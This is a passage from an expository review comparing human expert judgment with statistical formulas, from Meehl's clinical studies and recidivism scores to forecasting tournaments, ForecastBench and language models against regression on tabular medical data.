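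Meehl also listed faults in the studies. Some researchers had tested a regression on the same cases that set its weights, which favours the formula. Eight of the 15 studies with several cues had put the formula at a disadvantage by using weights chosen by judgment or by other methods that were not optimal. Meehl also knew little about the skill of the judges. One was described only as a Bavarian physician, and Meehl did not consider his guesses a fair sample of psychiatric insight.

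Meehl argued that comparing the formula with the best clinician instead of the average one, as a defender of clinical judgment might prefer, would hardly have changed the score. He added that the best clinician in one study may only be the luckiest of several mediocre guessers. Telling skill from luck would require following the same clinicians over time. Three of Melton's 14 counsellors did better than the regression, but a few would probably have done so by luck even if all 14 were slightly worse than it.

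### Goldberg's clinicians

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg chose a task that looked more favourable to experts. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that gives a profile of scores, which clinicians use to judge whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic. If the meaning of one score depends on the others, an expert should have an advantage over a weighted sum of the scores.

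Dawes's comparison of weights included Goldberg's 861 patients. The clinicians reached 0.28 and the regression 0.46, and linear models of the clinicians closed only a sixth of that gap. Inconsistency explained a small part of the clinicians' shortfall, and most of the rest came from the weights they gave the scores.

Equal weights also did much worse than the regression, so the choice of weights mattered a good deal here. One likely reason is that general distress raises most MMPI scores together, although some point towards psychosis and others towards neurosis. Once a researcher reverses the scores that point towards neurosis, many of the correlations between scores become negative, which makes a weighted sum more sensitive to its weights.

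Goldberg also tried many formulas on the profiles, including configural ones, in which one cue changes the effect of another. In Grove and Meehl's later meta-analysis, configural formulas did better on average than the others, but almost all of that advantage came from Goldberg's study. Without it, the difference was about two percentage points. Expert readers of profiles may have been right that the scores interact, but the interactions added little to a forecast.

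In another experiment, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule that separated the two diagnoses correctly in about 70% of cases, but their judgments were still less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment on baseball by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. Participants picked the winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award in past seasons, knowing that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. The average participant got fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

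### Collecting information and combining it

In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer distinguished collecting information about a case from combining it into a forecast, two tasks that earlier writers had often treated as one. A psychiatrist collects information by noting that a patient is withdrawn, and combines it by predicting from all the notes that the patient will relapse. Sawyer also compared formulas with judges who had interviews or other information that the formulas lacked, and still found no evidence that the judges were better at combining information.

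People can be good at rating the individual features of a case but bad at combining them into an overall judgment. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated slides of patients' tissue on nine features and then gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patient lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly well.

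In one case in Meehl's book, skilled readers rated several features of clients' first interviews, and a crude index of these ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers forecast progress directly from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

Wittman's scale was similar in that psychiatrists supplied many of its cues. Grove and Meehl use it to answer clinicians who complain that statisticians trust only test scores. Even an impression such as "more anal than oral" can be a cue in a formula. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), several researchers have proposed that people should choose the cues and models should combine them.

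#### When the judge has more information

Comparing human judges and formulas on the same information is the cleanest test of how well each combines it. Libby gave loan officers financial information on 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% correctly, and a statistical method classified 82% correctly. Dawes and colleagues write that the formula has done better whenever both sides had the same data.

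In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the judge had all the information the formula had, plus more. They found no study in which the formula had more information than the judge.

In a Pennsylvania parole study, interviewers' ratings predicted outcomes less well than a few simple facts about the prisoners. Carroll and colleagues followed prisoners released in 1977 and 1978 after interviewers had rated their prospects and the danger they posed. About a quarter failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of these outcomes. A model that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of violent potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of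 the crime, while whether the parolee had used heroin in the past had a correlation of 0.45.

The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and refused parole in about 15%, so most of the prisoners the interviewers trusted least stayed in prison, where nobody could check the forecasts. Leaving out these prisoners probably lowered the interviewers' correlation with the outcome more than the model's. But the board refused so few prisoners that this is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.06.

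Admissions research has the same gap, since nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done. At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that single cues such as past grades predicted success in graduate school better than an admissions committee with fuller files did. A cutoff based on the formula would also have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before the department adopted the cutoff, Dawes secretly passed on some applicants who fell below it but seemed to have special strengths. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a real chance of admission. Whatever special strength an applicant below the cutoff had, some applicant above it had a comparable one. The cutoff therefore reproduced the committee's choices, but the test doesn't show that the excluded applicants would have failed.

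Human judges sometimes predict better than a formula when they have information it lacks. APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care, predicted less well than a specialist who had examined the patient, taken a history and looked at the X-rays. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed this kind of judgment in predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. In business forecasting, Blattberg and Hoch recommended giving equal weight to the model and the manager, because managers knew things that the models did not include.

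### The meta-analyses

Grove and Meehl's article summarises a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They looked for English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical forecast about the same people. Any method that always produced the same output from the same inputs counted as mechanical, from a cutoff on a single cue to an early artificial intelligence program. The researchers excluded studies in which the judge and the mechanical method each had information the other lacked. They also excluded comparisons in which only the judge could decline to answer, unless the undecided answers could count as an intermediate level of certainty.

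This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Each study counted once, through its median difference, so a study that tested many formulas had no more influence on the score than a study that tested one. Grove and his colleagues transformed percentages and correlations to put them on one scale. On that scale, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a judge who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time, or to correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. They treated smaller differences as ties.

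Of the 136 studies, the formula was more accurate in 64 (47%), the judge was more accurate in 8 (6%), and the two tied in 64 (47%). If the methods were equally good, each should have been more accurate in about half of the 72 studies that were not ties. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight studies that favored the judge, such as a type of clinician or outcome, but found none. They attributed those eight results to sampling error and to the judges' additional information.

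The band for ties is wide. Libby's loan officers, at 74% against 82%, would fall just inside it. So would a judge who was right 90% of the time against a formula that was right 95% of the time, even though the judge made twice as many mistakes. A sceptic can correctly say that the formula failed to win in more than half the studies, but that doesn't necessarily mean an institution loses little by keeping its experts.

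Grove and Meehl count ties between clinicians and formulas in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. However, Grove and Meehl concede that a clinician paid $30 an hour who interprets an MMPI profile equally well in 10 to 40 minutes is cheaper than a commercial computer report, which cost about $30 in 1996.

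The formulas' average advantage was modest, at 0.12 according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. If that is on the scale described above, a formula would be right about 62% of the time when a judge was right half the time. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, obtained a similar result for mental-health practitioners alone. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years, with 92 measured differences in accuracy. Across the 48 differences from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If that is a proportional increase, statistical methods would get about 68 forecasts in a hundred right when practitioners got 60 right. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available.

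Meehl had worried that the early studies used poor judges. The larger collection makes this explanation less likely, because its judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to highly trained medical specialists. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl say that clinicians who believe they are better than those in the studies should keep score of their own forecasts before claiming it.

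Weighted linear formulas did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. This is consistent with Dawes's results for equal weights, because he first put all his cues on a common scale. When raw scores are added, a score that runs from 0 to 100 dominates one that runs from 0 to 5.

#### Objections to the record

The outcomes that institutions record may favour formulas. For example, past grades are an obvious cue for future grades, but counsellors might care more about whether a student will flourish, which institutions don't record. A meta-analysis can't remove this concern because it can only include measured outcomes. The concern is a weaker defence of the judges' forecasts, though, because researchers asked them to predict the recorded outcome, and most of them saw the same past grades that the formula used.

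Clinicians also object that a formula from one hospital may not suit another's patients. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinician's experience has the same limitation, and that a formula with somewhat wrong weights usually still works. If local patients do differ, a clerk can check the formula by recording a few hundred forecasts and outcomes. This answer holds better for ranking cases than for estimating probabilities, because a different local base rate can make the probabilities systematically too high or too low.

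Another complaint is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats an individual. Grove and Meehl reply that no sensible patient who asked a doctor how often an operation succeeds would accept the answer that every patient is unique. They do admit a real difficulty, because a patient belongs to many groups with different success rates, and it is not obvious which rate to use.

### Medicine, where judges have held their own

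Recent reviews of medical forecasting are much less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at forecasting the course of an illness. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models were better calibrated in those.

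These counts are not directly comparable with Grove and Meehl's, because the 124 comparisons come from only 29 studies, and one study with many measures can weigh heavily. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues also judged 39 of the 41 studies to have a high risk of bias. Still, their figures show nothing like Grove and Meehl's split of 64 studies favoring formulas and 8 favoring human judges.

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, reached a similar conclusion about diagnosis. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a formula and doctors. In 36 of these, the formula and the doctors missed the condition in similar proportions of the patients they cleared, though in nine of the 36 the formula cleared more patients. In eight comparisons the formula missed more cases, and in two it missed fewer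 but raised more false alarms.

Many of these differences reflect the choice of cutoff. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs, doctors cleared 67% of the patients and missed 29% of the clots. A checklist called the PERC rule missed 4% of the clots but cleared 24% of the patients. These results don't show whether the doctors or the rule better distinguished patients with clots from those without, because more cautious doctors would also have missed fewer clots and cleared fewer patients. In another study, of 7,940 patients, the doctors and a formula called the Wells score happened to use similar cutoffs. The doctors found 69% of the clots and correctly cleared 70% of the patients without one, while the Wells score found 68% and correctly cleared 72%.

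Several things could explain why doctors do better here than Meehl's clinicians did. Doctors usually examine the patient, so they rarely have exactly the same information as the formula. Sanders and colleagues also required each formula to be tested on patients from a different time or place than the patients used to set its weights, which is a harder test than some older formulas were given. In 33 of their 46 comparisons, doctors collected information on a structured form that could include the formula's own cues, and the form may have improved their judgment. The doctors and formulas are also not fully separate, because one item in the Wells score is the doctor's opinion of whether another diagnosis is less likely.

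In most studies where researchers calculated the formula's result afterwards, Sanders and colleagues could not tell whether those researchers already knew who had the disease. That knowledge would tend to help the formula, so this possible bias can't explain why the formulas did no better.

Results vary widely between studies. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke*, followed 931 stroke patients in Edinburgh for six months. Among patients who were alive and independent at the end, doctors had correctly predicted a good outcome for 96%, and five statistical models had done so for 94% to 96%. A forecaster can score well on this measure by rarely predicting a bad outcome, so a full comparison also needs the percentage of bad outcomes that each predicted correctly.

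*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) reports that, in a trial of treatment for self-injury, a random forest correctly predicted the outcome for 67% of patients and clinicians for 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the clinicians' forecasts to the model did not improve it, and the clinicians did not become more accurate as they treated more patients. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine specialists in newborn care predicted which very small babies would fail to grow properly. They reached an AUROC of 0.51, hardly better than chance, and agreed little with one another.

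### Predicting reoffending

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a result that seemed to reverse the usual lesson. They tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. Its formula is a trade secret, but according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it draws on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison, and returns a score from 1 to 10.

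Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online who had little or no experience of criminal justice, and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS, which is a clear tie by Grove and Meehl's standard.

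In the same experiment, Dressel and Farid found a result that fits the older research much better: a regression using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. This counts against the idea that a long questionnaire and a secret formula must predict better than two facts from a criminal record. It also means that a tie with COMPAS is only weak evidence against formulas in general.

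*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and again found people and algorithms about equally accurate under similar conditions. On three other datasets, the algorithms were more accurate, by an especially large margin when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid's participants had received this feedback throughout, so by their fiftieth defendant they had seen the outcomes of 49 cases and could well have learned roughly how often people in the sample reoffended. A judge or parole officer may wait years to learn an outcome or may never learn it.

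The algorithms also did better than people when both had more cues, as we would expect if the algorithms' advantage comes from how they combine cues. With only a few cues, an untrained person can roughly imitate a formula by paying attention to youth and a long criminal record. With each added cue, the person has one more thing to weigh consistently and one more detail that they may overweight.

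## Forecasting tournaments: people, language models and statistical baselines

Hospitals and parole boards keep a file on each case, which a researcher can give to both a person and a formula. Questions about world events, such as whether a government will fall or a currency will lose value, come with no such file, and the people forecasting them choose their own reading. Researchers can therefore rarely give people and formulas the same inputs, and they also have to decide what a simple statistical forecast would look like.

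For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In a typical question, they estimated the probabilities that a quantity such as a country's growth rate or military spending would stay about the same, rise or fall. Tetlock compared their estimates with equal probabilities for all three outcomes, base rates, simple rules that extended the recent past, and time-series regressions, which forecast a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities.

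The experts' forecasts were about as accurate as assigning every outcome a probability of one third. They did not clearly beat the crude extrapolation rules in any field, and the time-series regressions were the most accurate. Experts were hardly more accurate inside their own speciality than outside it. Those who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but they were also less accurate than the regressions.

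The extrapolation rules beat the experts even though each rule used only the history of one series and the experts could read anything they liked. Dawes and colleagues consider winning with less information the clearest kind of evidence in a formula's favour. The result covers only outcomes with years of records, because extrapolation needs past data.

### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% or so, whom it called superforecasters, into small teams. Most of them stayed well ahead of the other volunteers the following year, so luck cannot explain much of their lead. According to Hindustan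 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

Superforecasters scored above average on tests of reasoning, changed their forecasts often and in small steps, and improved by arguing with capable teammates. The project also trained volunteers to start from a base rate. A later analysis of the same tournament, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that training, teamwork and talent selection all worked partly by reducing noise. In lens model terms, superforecasters had removed some of the inconsistency that usually makes a judge less accurate than a linear model of the judge's own judgments.

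The project's official forecasts, which won the tournament, also came from a formula. It averaged the probabilities that volunteers had reached by holistic judgment, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the average away from 50%.

Superforecasters have mostly been compared with other people. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, claims that superforecasters beat the competing research teams by 35% to 72% and intelligence analysts with access to classified information by over 30%, according to Longterm Wiki. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ordinary ones, and that prediction markets tied with polls that ask for probabilities. None of these contests gave superforecasters and a linear model the same list of cues, so they don't show whether the best human forecasters would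 be an exception to the usual result.

One reason is that such a test is hard to build. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes geopolitics as poorly suited to algorithms, because much of the relevant information is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

#### People who can see a statistical forecast

IARPA's next large tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, combined people with statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. Over eight months, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions. Some could see a machine-generated forecast before giving their own, and others saw only the historical data. SAGE then pooled human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters.

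The pooled forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the machine's forecast also did better than those who saw only the data. This fits Sawyer's distinction between collecting information and combining it, since people given a chart of past values still have to combine them, whereas a statistical forecast already combines them. The main comparison was with people alone, so it measures what the models added to human judgment but gives little evidence of whether people improved on the models' forecasts.

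### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test with two kinds of question. Every two weeks a program issues new questions about events that have not happened yet, which rules out memorised answers.

Dataset questions apply a fixed template to a public data series on protests and armed conflict, economic indicators, weather, Wikipedia statistics or stock prices. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than this month's by a given date. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and require one probability each. Current rounds are split equally between the two kinds, and the overall score is the average of the scores on each.

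When a forecaster skips a question, the benchmark fills the gap with a naive forecast. On a market question, this is the crowd's own forecast on the day the answers are due, which is very hard to beat. On a dataset question it is 50%, which is weaker than any of Tetlock's baselines except equal chances.

Suppose a question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher in a month's time, and that this happened in 36 of the past 120 months, a base rate of 30%. If that rate continues, always answering 30% gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A rule that also uses the current number of protests should do better still, because an increase is more likely after a month with unusually few protests than after one with unusually many.

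#### Dataset questions in 2026

In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, the best language models did about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores for October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary table that covers only those questions.

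The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, and the AI systems answer new ones, so ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each question is and adjust the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know the templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters, and can prepare for them. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster points out that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but these objections are sound. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

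Even a fair comparison with superforecasters would not show how well a simple formula would do on the dataset questions. The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a forecaster who is as wrong as possible scores 0, an uninformed guess scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives the superforecasters an overall index of 69.3 in early July. Their market score was around 76 at the time, so their dataset score must have been about 63.

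A score of 63 is far above 50, but whether it is impressive depends on the questions. Leaving the adjustment aside, a constant forecast at the base rate would score 54 if 30% of the events happened and 70 if only 10% did. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models may have an advantage here because the work is largely looking up data and establishing base rates. If so, the AI systems may be catching up with people by doing what Tetlock's formulas did, and comparing them with a fitted time-series model would reveal more than comparing them with a superforecaster.

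#### Market questions in 2026

Market questions are about single events such as elections and wars, although relevant data exist for some of them. For example, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mentions a question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in the summer of 2026. The system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

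The question files include the crowd's forecast, usually a market price, from ten days before the answers are due. A forecaster can therefore get a good score by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates that score. The table shows the market scores of 11 August 2026 and their corresponding Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
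|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Market price on the day answers were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Copying the price in the question file | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own language models, shown the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The benchmark's own models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price. Seeing the price helped them a lot, but they would have scored higher by repeating it, because their changes made it less accurate on average. Melton's counsellors similarly tended to do worse than the regression whose forecast they had seen. Three-quarters of all entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than an entry that copied the price would have.

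Compared with the more recent market price on the due date, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate. No entry was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate on an ordinary test without this correction, which is fair to use for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill score of 17%. They had also seen a market price, and some mentioned it in their written explanations.

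The index also drifts, so comparing scores from different months can mislead. In April the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index is scaled to the markets' error, which was larger on the later questions. The AI systems did improve over the same months. In April the best one scored slightly below the due-date price, 75.8 to 76.3, and in August Cassi's system scored more than four points above it.

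#### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting site, holds a contest that avoids some of these problems because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

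ForecastBench often compares one language model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the group's typical member. A reader raised this objection to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, and comparing a team of bots with a team of people answers it. But pooling forecasts does not make up for weak bots. A team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus contest lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

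The leading entries are specialised systems built around language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the systems that start-ups build around them.

### Why a market price is not a simple statistical model

Benchmarks often use the market price as the baseline. The price is a forecast that other people have already made, not the output of a formula, although anyone can copy it mechanically. Traders may rely on news, private knowledge, polls or their own regressions, and those with more money at stake move the price further. Nobody can list the cues behind the price or calculate it for a question without bets.

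Prediction market prices increasingly reflect the forecasts of language models as well as people's. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting firm, bets on the prediction market Kalshi whenever a price is wrong by its system's estimate, and had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. If many firms do this, an AI system that loses to the market is losing partly to other AI systems. Losing to the market therefore doesn't show how a language model compares with a regression or a base rate.

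*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that controls the inputs more tightly. A single search program, based on GPT-4o, collects news about each event, and every language model receives the same articles along with the latest market prices and trading volumes. Differences between the models' forecasts therefore come from how they use the information. The evaluation covers 72,136 yes-or-no questions about 1,367 events. Many of the models were well calibrated, but their forecasts incorporated new information more slowly than the markets did as the outcome approached.

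Prophet Arena also compares language models with the market price, and here every model receives that price as an input. This makes the benchmark a good test of how language models compare with one another and of whether they can improve on the crowd's forecast. Comparing them with a formula on the same inputs would require adding one, such as a regression on the price, the trading volume and the time left.

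### Base rates within a subject

A base rate is a proper statistical baseline for single events. The Claude models modestly beat one in a Polymarket test by Li and colleagues that gave the models only the question. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than the base rate.

The models' scores varied much more between subjects than between versions of Claude. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, which seems to show that it understands diplomacy better than football. But the study set one base rate for the whole period, and each subject has its own. The decomposition of the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why this matters:

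Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate groups of cases with different outcome rates. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of events that happened, and it equals the Brier score of forecasting p for every event. A model beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its squared calibration error. When the events in a subject are rare, a model can get a low Brier score without beating the base rate.

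The last column of the table, calculated from Opus 4.1's scores, gives the share of Yes answers at which forecasting that same share for every question would have tied with Opus 4.1. If Yes answers were rarer than this, the constant forecast would have scored better.

| Subject | Questions | Brier score of Opus 4.1 | Share of Yes at which a constant ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 12% |
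| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 14% |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 20% |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 21% |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 23% |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 29% |

If three or fewer of the 34 geopolitical questions ended in Yes, a constant forecast would have beaten the model in geopolitics, its best subject by Brier score. The weather result is doubtful for the same reason. Betting sites often split a quantity into bands, only one of which can be right, so with seven temperature bands only 14% of the questions end in Yes. In sports, where many contests are close to even, a score of 0.205 could show real skill. The ranking of subjects by skill score might therefore be almost the reverse of the ranking by Brier score.

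In Lu's (2025) *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, most of the 12 models scored better on politics than on economics. Lu suggests that this may be partly because the economic questions split figures into bands, and partly because the models are weak with numbers. Bands make a Yes outcome rarer, which should lower, and so improve, the Brier score of any forecaster who allows for it. If the models still did worse, they probably failed to use the base rate that the bands imply.

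### What changes when a model can search

A question-only test gives a language model very little information, and the systems that now match superforecasters all search for more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls search arguably the most critical part of good forecasting. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by replaying 230 past Polymarket events for 12 models, with a store of 18.8 million dated news articles. At each date, a model could search only the articles published by then. Access to research tools improved every model's Brier score. Models with tools also forecast better as an event neared its end, averaging 0.670 over the opening third of its duration and 0.606 over the final third. Models without tools did not improve.

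Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores are high and on a different scale from scores for yes-or-no questions. All 12 models did worse than the market, which scored 0.498, while the best model scored 0.546. The models did not see the market prices, so this gap measures their own forecasting better than a ForecastBench market score does.

Giving a model more text does not always improve its forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions with and without news articles published before each question opened. With news, GPT-4.1 went from 40% to 68% correct on finance but from 64% to 44% on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so one answer changes the result by four percentage points, and some of these differences may be chance. The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than its percentages.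 GPT-4.1 reportedly got 88% of the geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40, but a forecaster who is on the correct side of 50% that often cannot have a Brier score above 0.34. The model was probably reporting confidence in its answer, which Karkar and Chopra then scored as the probability of Yes.

In two individual mistakes, a model abandoned something close to a base rate or a persistence forecast because of a vivid detail, an error Meehl warned about in his broken-leg argument. One model correctly forecast that applications for MATS, a research training programme, would open in March as in earlier years. It changed its answer to No after a search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Another model correctly forecast that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to close above 6,050 on a given day, then reversed its forecast after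 reading several days of excited headlines.

Search also means that language models and statistical models no longer forecast from the same inputs. A regression uses the variables a researcher chose. A language model's inputs depend on its searches, and in Forecast-Dojo it may retrieve different articles each time it forecasts the same question on the same date. Researchers can partly restore common inputs by saving what the model retrieved and coding it into variables for a formula, or by giving every forecaster the same fixed set of articles, as Prophet Arena does for its language models.

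The two kinds of forecaster are becoming harder to tell apart. Forecast-Dojo lets its language models write and run programs, and its listed uses for this include estimating base rates and running simulations. A language model that downloads a data series, fits a time-series regression and submits the result has made a statistical forecast, and its own contribution is the choice of data and formula.

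## Experiments on tables of data: language models against regression

Researchers can match inputs more closely with tables than with questions about world events, because they can give the same row to a language model and to a regression. Each row is a case and each column is a cue. A program first writes the row out as text for the language model. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) reports a test on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this test, one patient's row becomes a line that starts "Age: 38, Glasgow Coma Scale score: 14" and continues through 18 more cues with their units. The prompt begins with an instruction to predict whether the patient survives or dies. Solved cases appear in the same form, each followed by its outcome.

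The language model answers with a single word, and the researchers record the probability it assigned to that word. The regression takes the same columns as numbers and fits its weights to the same patients with known outcomes. Some studies also use fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model's parameters using cases with known outcomes. Fine-tuning can use a thousand cases or more, while the prompts in these tests held at most 50.

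### A lead of two patients

*Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares seven language models with a logistic regression at telling people with Parkinson disease from healthy volunteers. The task is diagnosis rather than forecasting, but the design is the same. All eight models received the same ten inputs, including movement examination scores, a smell test and brain scan measurements.

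The regression classified 119 of the 122 test participants correctly (97.5%), and the best language models classified 121 correctly (99.2%). If two equally good forecasters disagreed about only two participants, one of them would finish two ahead by chance half the time.

The language models also had many more attempts than the regression, which had one version and no extensive tuning. The researchers tried four prompt layouts with the Llama models and two with the others, each with zero to three pairs of solved cases, for a total of 72 combinations of model and prompt. They reported each model's best prompt, judged on the same 122 people.

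Even with their best prompts, only four of the seven language models made fewer errors than the regression. Three of them made one error each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made two. GPT-4o made three, the same as the regression, while GPT-4o mini made six and Gemini 1.5 Flash made seven. A clinic that had to choose a language model in advance could have made up to two more correct diagnoses than with the regression, or up to four fewer.

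The researchers also tested the models on 31 participants who joined after the prompts were fixed, which makes this test cleaner, though it is very small. The regression made three errors and the language models made between one and five. After fine-tuning on roughly the same solved cases as the regression, GPT-4o mini made one error among the 122 earlier participants and none among the 31. This suggests that a small language model can learn such a task from data about as well as a regression can, though the samples are too small to show that it learns better.

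The task also left little room for either kind of model to improve. The study excluded patients whose scans looked normal and people who only showed early signs, so the groups were easy to tell apart. Tree models fitted to the training data, about a thousand solved cases, had picked the ten cues from 70 candidates. GPT-4o therefore benefited from those cases even though its best prompt contained none of them.

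### Larger tests on hospital records

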